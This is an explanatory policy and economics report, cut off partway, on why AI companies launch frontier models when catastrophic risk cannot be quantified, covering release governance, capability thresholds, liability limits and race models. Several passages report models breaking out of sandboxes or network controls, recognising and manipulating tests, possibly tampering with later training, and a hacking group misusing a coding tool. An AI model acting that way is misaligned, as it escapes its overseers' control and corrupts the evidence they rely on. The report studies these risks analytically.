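# Why AI companies tend to launch when catastrophic risk cannot be quantified, and how their incentives could be changed

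## Who decides on a release, and what an unquantified risk is

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. For every new model, the company makes a release decision, which covers whether to release the model and to whom (only its own staff, selected customers or everyone). Companies base most of these decisions on price, quality and timing. Some releases also carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, trillions of dollars in damage or loss of human control over AI. The companies do not deny this. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its autumn 2026 share offering that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers handle it irresponsibly, according to NDTV Profit. Nobody can say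 with any authority how large the chance is, but the companies still have to decide whether to release their models.

### Where a company can hold back

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages in a model's development and release. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model inside sandboxes, sealed computing environments that limit what the model can reach. In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, outside people and organisations get access, and a company may start with selected customers. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A company can therefore hold a model back at four points: the start of a training run, internal use, access for selected customers, and general release.

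OpenAI held back at several points in 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In August it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the network controls and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its strongest models, for 11 days according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to gain time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic has similar options. Its IPO prospectus states that safety assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use, as Sharma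 (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*.

The early steps matter because harm can occur before a public launch. Thieves can steal a model that is only on a company's own servers. A model that staff use to write code and run experiments could also interfere with the training of later models and with the evidence people use to judge whether those models are safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions this second danger.

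### Who recommends and who decides

All three companies have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to what the company's models can do. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can advise approving deployment or ask for further tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, but in August it said it was rewriting the framework. The November post is worded slightly more loosely, in that the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations. Perhaps this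 only lets the group skip minor cases.

At Anthropic, the chief executive decides on releases together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The two executives judge whether the assessment is adequate and what it implies for development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company that elects a majority of the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway. Risk Reports do not accompany every release, but Anthropic does a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more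 capable model.

Google DeepMind has worked under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) since April 2026. It is less clear who is involved in release decisions. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, a designated internal body must approve a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before the company can deploy a model broadly. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is mostly favourable but expresses reservations about a thin governance section and limited external accountability.

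So all three companies make the release decision internally. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who normally make it are also responsible for the company's commercial results.

### Capability levels in place of probabilities

The people deciding on a release mostly have evidence about what the model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists capability thresholds first among the policies' shared elements. These thresholds are levels at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

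OpenAI has two such levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it without sufficient safeguards. A model with Critical capability could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Google DeepMind bases its framework on Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic has four thresholds, one of which covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon.

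A capability level covers one link of a longer chain. For deliberate misuse, the chance of catastrophe is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(the model is capable) × P(someone tries) × P(the safeguards fail) × P(the harm reaches catastrophic scale)

Each factor after the first is conditional on the ones before it. Laboratory tests provide evidence about the first factor and weaker evidence about the third, but almost none about the second and fourth.

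A company may be unable to tell whether its model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its preliminary assessment of Astra in August 2026, concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, a judgement with no probability attached. Anthropic had already faced the same problem in biology. It said the available tests could neither exclude a high risk nor prove one, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's original promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, partly because unclear thresholds worked poorly as red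 lines.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly numerical. The company counts it as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the pace it would see without AI's help. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power (hardware and better algorithms together) by 9, a year at double pace would multiply it by 81. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's August figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Even with a numerical threshold, people with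 good access to the data had to make a judgement, and the number measures the speed of progress rather than the danger.

When Anthropic does write about likelihood, it often uses words rather than numbers. A central claim of its *Risk Report* (2026) is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". This roughly means a model has harmful aims across the board and no one has noticed. Two directors could both accept that claim but disagree about whether to launch, because one reads "very unlikely" as one in twenty and the other as one in ten thousand.

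### Risk with odds, and uncertainty without them

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which people can work out the odds, either from the structure of a game of chance or from records of many similar events, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with others.

House fires are a risk in Knight's sense. Suppose an insurer knows from past records that one house in 1,000 burns down each year, and it covers 100,000 houses worth $400,000 each. It should expect about 100 fires a year, and if the fires are independent of one another, the count will fall between 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20. A premium of $400 a house pays for the expected loss, and a little more covers costs and bad years. The insurer can set this premium without knowing which houses will burn.

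One unquantified risk is that somebody uses a new model to break into the control systems of a power grid and blacks out a country for weeks. There are no data on the outcomes of earlier attacks with a model of that strength, and there are not 100,000 similar models to pool it with.

Leonard Savage and other Bayesian statisticians did not accept Knight's distinction. They held that a person who chooses consistently always acts as if she had a probability in mind, and that one could infer it from the bets she would take. On this view, an executive who releases a model has shown that she puts the chance of disaster below some level. That seems right, but it gives only her own estimate. A colleague's may be a hundred times higher, with no data to decide between them. An unquantified risk, then, is one for which there may be many guesses but no probability estimate that informed people would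 accept as a basis for decision.

### Why AI catastrophe has no base rate

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. No AI catastrophe has happened so far, but that record reveals little about the risk. By a standard statistical rule, if an event has not occurred in *n* similar and independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. After 100 harmless releases the bound is 3 per cent per release, which is still far too high to be reassuring about a catastrophe.

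The trials also differ from one another. Companies release a frontier model largely because it can do things that earlier ones could not, so the record describes weaker systems. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. OpenAI has the same worry about safety cases. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI finds it hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

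Attackers also adapt. People who want a model's help with a weapon study its safeguards. Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard it recommends for its lowest weapons threshold, but it declines to guarantee this given "continually adaptive attackers". In September 2025 it detected hackers, whom it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group, manipulating its Claude Code programming tool to attack roughly 30 targets around the world. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Dividing the successes by the attempts would give a rate for only one group and one version of one tool, and both the attackers and Anthropic have since had time to learn from the attacks.

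Tests can also miss dangerous behaviour because a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave well in the test and badly outside it. Suppose testers run 10,000 trials and see no dangerous act. If the model recognised the trials as tests, the testers have measured how it behaves under observation, and another 10,000 similar trials would add very little. Anthropic writes in its policy that the technology may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and concedes in the August report that such awareness may be more prevalent than it believes. OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a model from going further. This should help, but only with awareness that developers can detect.

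None of this means that the chance is large. It could be tiny, and the evidence would look much the same.

### How executives speak of the number

Two researchers left Anthropic over what they saw as a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Shortly afterwards, in September 2026, Fortune asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the figure. The Indian Express (2026) reported that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. He said that whether the risk was 10, eight or six per cent, companies had to avoid taking it and could not let "egos or incentives for profit" get in the way.

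The two halves of that answer are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can estimate the chance, nobody can show that a company has brought it below six per cent. The researchers' figure also covers AI as a whole over ten years, whereas Altman has to decide on one model at a time. Spread evenly over 50 major releases, a 10 per cent chance comes to about 0.2 per cent each, so an executive can sincerely refuse a 10 per cent risk and still approve every release. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take some 1,400 releases without a catastrophe to establish that a release is even that safe.

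Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It also said it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, or that it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict.

The people who decide on a release have figures for expected revenue and the monthly computing bill, but no agreed figure for the danger. The thesis of this report is that when nobody can quantify a catastrophic risk, AI companies tend to launch, because the people who decide keep much of the gain and bear little of the possible loss. The thesis would be false if companies routinely held back finished, profitable models over dangers that nobody could quantify, when no incident, government or customer forced them to. It would also be false if a company that had to bear the whole loss would have launched the same models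 on the same dates.

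## The gap between private and public loss

Most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would be what economists call an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, a factory owner who dumps waste in a river saves money, and the people downstream get dirty water. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how far an externality could shift the decision to release an AI system.

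### The break-even probability

Suppose a company has finished a model and can either launch it now or wait three months for more tests and better safeguards. Let G be what the company gains by launching now, and let p be the chance of catastrophe that the early launch adds. If the catastrophe happens, the company can lose at most its equity, E, which is the value of its shareholders' stake. Launching now is therefore worth

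G − p × E

to the company. This is above zero as long as p is below G/E, the company's break-even probability. (If the catastrophe also wipes out the gain, the exact figure is G/(G + E), which is almost the same when G is small compared with E.) Society as a whole, if it gained the same G, would have to count the entire loss, L, and should stop at G/L.

The figures below are illustrative. The company gains $20 billion by launching now and has equity of $1.2 trillion. The catastrophe costs either $5 trillion or $100 trillion, and the larger sum is a little less than a year of world output.

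| Whose loss | Size of the loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| The company's | $1.2 trillion | 1.7 per cent |
| Society's, smaller catastrophe | $5 trillion | 0.4 per cent |
| Society's, larger catastrophe | $100 trillion | 0.02 per cent |

If the early launch adds a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, then on average the company gains a net $8 billion, while society loses a net $30 billion in the smaller case and $980 billion in the larger one.

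The company's break-even probability divided by society's is L/E, because G cancels out. In the example, the company accepts about 4 times as much risk as society should in the smaller case and about 83 times as much in the larger. A more lucrative launch raises both break-even probabilities but does not change their ratio. The possibility that rivals will launch first raises the company's G.

An unquantified risk can be low enough for the company to accept but too high for society. If informed guesses about the probability that a launch causes a catastrophe range from 0.01 to 1 per cent, all of them are below the company's limit, but most of that range is above society's limit for the larger catastrophe. The company could therefore take every guess seriously and still launch.

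### Why the company's loss has a ceiling

Limited liability is one reason the company counts losses only up to E. Shareholders can lose what they put into a company, but its creditors cannot take their personal assets. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) showed how this encourages owners to take risks once a company has debts. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and debts of $90 million. If it does nothing, its shareholders own $10 million. It could instead make a bet that leaves it with either $140 million or $40 million, at even odds. The bet loses $10 million on average, but the shareholders end up with either $50 million or nothing, which is worth $25 million on average. They therefore gain $15 million on average, while the lenders lose $25 million.

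Lenders can anticipate this problem, so they charge more interest or write limits on risk into the loan. Jensen and Meckling argued that the owners therefore pay for much of the problem themselves. The future victims of an AI catastrophe cannot protect themselves this way, because they have no contract with the company in which to set terms.

Steven Shavell described the other mechanism in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person or company is judgement-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes, and harm beyond its assets does nothing to deter it. Shavell found that such parties take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. The two mechanisms overlap but are distinct. Abolishing limited liability would let victims reach the fortunes of large shareholders, but a big enough catastrophe would exhaust those too.

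Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes a hypothetical example of this gap from Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI at the White House in 2025. In it, Anthropic releases a model that somebody uses for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put Anthropic's worth at $800 billion, so a lawsuit for a fraction of the damage would bankrupt it. He concluded that a company has "little incentive" to avoid such an event if avoiding it costs real money today. Ball does not generally advocate AI regulation, but Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 5/12/2026*, quotes him as calling catastrophic risk the one niche in which he affirmatively supports it.

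Baker thinks "little incentive" is too loose, so he calculates how large the incentive is. He assumes that a company worth $800 billion would be indifferent to claims beyond about $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish first. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion loss, avoiding the event is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company. Baker also assumes that the first dollars spent on safety reduce risk more than later ones. In his model, a company that considers only its own losses bears 8 per cent of the total loss and spends $13.3 million on safety, which is 38 per cent of the $35.2 million it would spend if it counted society's losses. The remaining risk is about 1 in 46,000 with the lower spending and 1 in 570,000 with the higher. Baker chose the rate at which safety spending reduces risk, so the amounts are only an illustration. The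 gap in remaining risk is proportionally larger than the gap in spending because of the diminishing returns he assumes.

A pandemic that a model helped somebody start could plausibly cause a loss as large as Ball's figure of $5 trillion. Covid-19, which an article on AI liability in Lawfare (also summarised on the Oxford Law Blogs, 2025) uses as a yardstick, cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A cyberattack would have to be far larger than any so far to cause a $5 trillion loss. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimated that even an attack costing $100 billion, a fiftieth of that amount, would require a blackout of about 100 million people for roughly a week. Such a blackout would be some 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record.

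A $100 billion loss is also well within the equity of the company in the example. If a court made the company pay for all of it, the company would have the right incentive despite the ceiling. The judgement-proof problem affects only losses larger than the company can pay. The ceiling also wouldn't matter in the case of human extinction. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, pointed out that nobody could hold a developer liable for anything afterward.

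The calculation overstates companies' caution in one respect, because it assumes that a company responsible for a catastrophe always loses everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a market failure that can also occur with much smaller harms, in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. It notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and gives the example of sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, where the cost of developing the product does not include the harm to the victim. If there is only a one in four chance that anyone traces a catastrophe to the company and makes it pay, its expected loss falls to a quarter of E and its break-even probability rises from 1.7 to 6.7 per cent. Ball's cyberattack could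 be such a case, since the developer could blame the criminal who carried it out. Kling similarly says that catastrophic risks come from bad humans and that he would not call them risks from AI.

Customers push companies towards safety, but mostly to protect themselves. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines running a semiconductor plant with AI agents and says he would want very firm guarantees that the developer would not share his data with competing plants. A developer that could not give them would lose the sale. A town that a stranger attacks with the help of a model has no such influence, because it is not the one buying the product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) distinguishes these cases. Companies may invest too little in protecting customers if customers cannot find out how safe a product is, and better information can help correct this.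 Harm to people who never bought the product is an externality, and informing the buyers does not remove it.

### Executives would die too

If a model killed everyone, it would kill the people who run AI companies and their children, and company law would not limit that loss. This is a good objection to treating E as all that a company's leaders have to lose.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, replies that a large personal gain can still outweigh a small chance of a terrible personal loss. In its example, a person must either deploy the largest model to date or try to call the project off, which would badly damage her career. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is the dangerous one. She cares a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as about her career. Even if she valued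 humanity's future at ten careers, a 1 per cent chance of losing it would count for a tenth of a career. If calling off the project would set her back by half a career, she would go ahead unless she valued humanity's future at more than 50 careers.

On the earlier figures, a chief executive who owns 1 per cent of the company would earn $200 million from an early launch and lose shares worth $12 billion in a catastrophe. Suppose she also counts her own death and her family's as a loss of $20 billion, meaning that she would pay $20 million to remove a one in a thousand chance of it. Her break-even probability then falls from 1.7 to about 0.6 per cent. This makes her much more careful, but she still accepts some 30 times the risk that society should when L is $100 trillion, because she leaves out the deaths of people outside her family, which society has to count.

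AI Impacts adds that extinction would probably come decades after the decisions that caused it, and that people care less about future strangers than about themselves today. This part of the reply is less convincing now, because some people worried about AI expect the danger within a few years, and an executive who agreed with them could not treat it as a later generation's problem.

Conscience might also restrain executives when fear does not. In 1759, Adam Smith imagined a European who sleeps soundly after hearing that an earthquake has swallowed China, but who would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger in the morning. Smith thought that almost anyone would still recoil from sacrificing China to save the finger, because conscience corrects for the bias. But the disaster in his example is certain, whereas an executive deals with a small, disputed chance of one and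 can sincerely believe that nothing will happen.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, shows that the leaders of these companies know about the danger. Altman spoke repeatedly in 2023 of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. Both continued anyway. Häggström lists several possible motives, including short-term incentives and the belief that humanity is safer if one's own company builds the most advanced AI first, so their decision to continue does not prove that the shared danger fails to restrain them. An executive who holds that belief expects launching to make catastrophe less likely overall. She therefore takes p to be negative and would launch even if her company had to bear the whole of L.

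### Benefits that fall on other people

The weakest assumption in the calculation so far is that G is the same for society as for the company. A new model also benefits its users, often by more than they pay. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators captured about 2 per cent of the total value of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers.

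Let B be the full benefit to society of launching now, including the company's share. Society's break-even probability is then B/L. If the company captures 2.2 per cent of the benefit, which is Nordhaus's more exact figure, a G of $20 billion implies a B of about $900 billion. Society's break-even probability for a $5 trillion catastrophe rises from 0.4 to 18 per cent, far above the company's 1.7 per cent. The company would then be too cautious and hold back models that society ought to want. For a $100 trillion catastrophe, society's break-even probability rises to only 0.9 per cent, which is still below the company's, so the company is still too willing to launch.

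The result reverses when the company's share of the benefit, G/B, is smaller than its share of the loss, E/L. A company with equity of $1.2 trillion bears 24 per cent of a $5 trillion loss, so it is too cautious if it captures less than 24 per cent of the benefit. It bears 1.2 per cent of a $100 trillion loss. If it captures Nordhaus's share of the benefit, it is too cautious when the loss is below about $55 trillion.

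That is a serious problem for anyone who argues from damage of a few trillion dollars, as Ball did. But Nordhaus's figure covers half a century of technology, and a release decision usually concerns a delay of a few months. If a model is worth $1 trillion a year to users, a three-month wait costs them $250 billion when they have no alternative, but only $25 billion when existing models already provide nine-tenths of the benefit. With the company's own $20 billion added, society's limit for a $5 trillion catastrophe is 5.4 per cent in the first case and 0.9 per cent in the second. The company's limit of 1.7 per cent is too low in the first case and too high in the second. The second case seems more realistic when several companies offer models of similar strength.

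Part of G may not be a gain to society. If a customer switches from Gemini to ChatGPT because OpenAI launched first, OpenAI gains a subscription and Google loses one, and society gains only the difference in quality. A launch can also do harm without causing a catastrophe. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists carbon emissions, water use, electronic waste and misinformation among the harms that AI companies do not fully bear, and these reduce B. Waiting can also have external benefits. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that safer products benefit people who do not buy them, and that companies tend to underinvest in such benefits.

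Courts would also have to weigh losses against benefits. A company that had to pay for every loss but kept only a small part of each benefit might hold back useful models. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence to other forms of liability for AI partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others.

Human extinction is the case in which external benefits help the company's argument least. Even at a modest $1 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. The company's equity is 0.015 per cent of that loss, so the company would be too cautious only if it captured an even smaller share of the benefit. The way to avoid this problem is to count improvements in humanity's chances of survival as benefits, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has done. According to Häggström, Aaronson would accept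 up to a 2 per cent chance that AI development causes extinction, because AI might protect humanity from other threats. Aaronson calls this number his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against accepting that much risk for each new model, since extinction would then be more likely than not after about 35 releases.

A one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls a great many for a single product. But he does not declare such a risk forbidden on that basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about whether it is legitimate to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Expected-value reasoning is therefore most open to dispute for the largest catastrophes, where the gap between private and public loss is clearest. The reasoning is sound for damage of a few trillion dollars, but whether to launch then depends on how much users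 lose by waiting.

### Risk without consent

Some people would object to weighing benefits against losses at all, because the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it. Häggström illustrates this with a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it starts to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. They say no, and he waits. When Häggström wrote, in August 2025, Altman was about to decide on the release of GPT-5 and had asked few or perhaps none of the 8 billion people whose lives might be at stake.

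In medicine, a doctor needs the patient's informed consent in such cases. Häggström finds that this rule does not transfer well to projects that affect everyone. If every person could veto such a project, none would ever go ahead, and much of the technological progress that made people richer would have been impossible. Without a veto, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it, so it would be misleading to speak of informed consent.

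He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know the subject well. His objection does not depend on the expected value of a launch. He argues that even if the companies succeed and no catastrophe follows, they will probably disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and that doing this without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice. A company that paid for all the damage it caused could still face this objection. However, consent would be hard to obtain from everyone at risk, because an election in the United States, where the leading companies are based, would give no say to the roughly 96 per cent of people who live elsewhere.

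## Competition to be first

The threat of a rival's launch raises a company's break-even probability. Economists and AI researchers have modelled how strong this pressure is when several companies face it at once.

### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

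A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and success is worth 1 to the winner. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 if the team does not care who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that lowers its safety level improves its chance of winning, but a win is then more likely to end in disaster. The balance depends on the number of teams and on what they know. For a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

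| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Only their own capability | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 per cent | 67 per cent |

Adding teams usually increases the risk of disaster. A team's carelessness causes a disaster only if that team wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them, so each has less reason to be careful. But adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

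The danger also tends to increase when teams know one another's capabilities. The leading team then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is very few if a rival is close behind. Today's frontier companies are roughly in this position, since they can all try one another's released models. Teams in the theoretical model still race and cut precautions even though they would all lose everything in a disaster.

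A laboratory experiment offers some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people's choices depended on their position in the race, their opponent's behaviour and how the first round had gone. These findings came from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered. The risk fell only on the person who took it. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people behave without one.

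### What a month of delay has to achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a similar race among three companies, which Gan calls labs, during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

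A larger research share shortens the takeoff period, which leaves less time to learn how to control the models. Safety knowledge accumulates month by month and makes every later stage less dangerous. But delay also adds months in which a risky model already in use could cause a catastrophe. In Gan's main scenario, delay reduces the danger on balance.

The labs share this danger, because a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the value of all three. They also compete for a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's final value. Each lab has a 33 per cent chance of winning the prize when all three are level, but a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance.

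Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For small risks the two numbers are almost equal, while a 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of 1.39. The next step is to ask how much H would have to fall, if all three labs slowed down by a month, before a single lab would be willing to slow down. That amount is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.0025), κ is the strength of a one-month head start (0.075) and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). With three labs it comes to about 0.083.

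If one of the three labs delays by a month, its expected value falls by 0.25 per cent because profits arrive later, and by another 2.5 per cent because it is less likely to win the prize. The delay is therefore worthwhile to the lab only if it lowers H by at least 0.0275. But a lab that waits alone slows only its own research, which produces a third of the danger, so a month's delay by all three labs would have to lower H by about 0.083 for one lab's share to be enough. If all three waited together, none would lose ground to the others, and a fall of 0.0025 would be enough.

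Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint value. In this scenario, the takeoff period lasts 18 months when labs race and 69 months under the common rule. The two middle rows of the table show the results when one cause of the race is removed at a time.

| Situation | Fall in H needed for a month's delay | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
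|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 0.083 | 50 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Labs race, but each also counts the danger it causes its rivals | 0.0275 | 3.1 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.0075 | 0.33 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06 per cent | 5.8 per cent |

The share of the danger due to the contest for the prize depends on whether Gan removes the contest before or after he makes each lab count the danger to its rivals. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule. Removing it second closes only 39 per cent of the gap, and the average of the two is 65 per cent. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap if done first and 20 per cent if done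 second, for an average of 44 per cent.

The two causes multiply each other, so addressing either one can have a large effect. Labs that had to take into account the whole danger to the industry would cut research from 50 to 3.1 per cent even with the prize in place, and would not keep to the same dates. *The Suicide Region* (2025), which models the race as a decision about when to give up the option of waiting, concludes that the race stops only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves.

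### Restraint by one lab, open publication and the accord

One lab can reduce the danger by itself, but by much less than all three labs could together. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if all three labs adopted it. The proportion is similar for a limit of 10 per cent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 68 per cent if one lab adopts it and to 52 per cent if all three do.

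By Gan's formulas, a cautious lab that cuts research to 0.06 per cent finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Open publication works much better in the model. If every lab immediately published its findings about capabilities, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all three at once. Each would then bear the full danger its research adds, so the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan notes that real publication would fall short of this because labs publish late, they keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan interprets catastrophe as AI acting against its developers' intentions, so the model omits another danger, that published findings could help people misuse AI.

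In the model, the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Audits could still lead labs to do more safety research. If every lab used 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The labs would give up some of the extra safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would reduce the chance to 4.1 per cent.

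### How far the figures can be trusted

The 75 per cent is an assumption that Gan takes, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then chooses the strength of competition that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether it is that strong.

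The fit fails when takeoff at full speed would last less than about 13 months, because no contest strength produces a 50 per cent research share. A short takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so a lab that hurries avoids more exposure and delay is worth less. If Gan keeps the original strength, the labs race even harder, at 95 per cent.

The fit also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because ordinary impatience and the failure to count rivals' losses are then enough to push labs past 50 per cent without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent, although the researchers were not asked to assume a race at full speed. Someone who accepts those lower figures has less reason to blame competition.

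Gan leaves out the labs' income from customers during takeoff and the benefits to those customers. The common rule also ignores losses to everyone except the labs. Its research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a complete halt, which few governments would accept. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave a lower estimate, but for a different question and with a much lower threshold for catastrophe. On average, they gave a 16.6 per cent chance that competition between developers or states would cause more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses by late 2030. With practical safeguards in place, their estimate fell below 10 per cent.

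### When rivals would slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm is above it. The disaster would end both firms' profits, and the firms do not count anyone else's losses.

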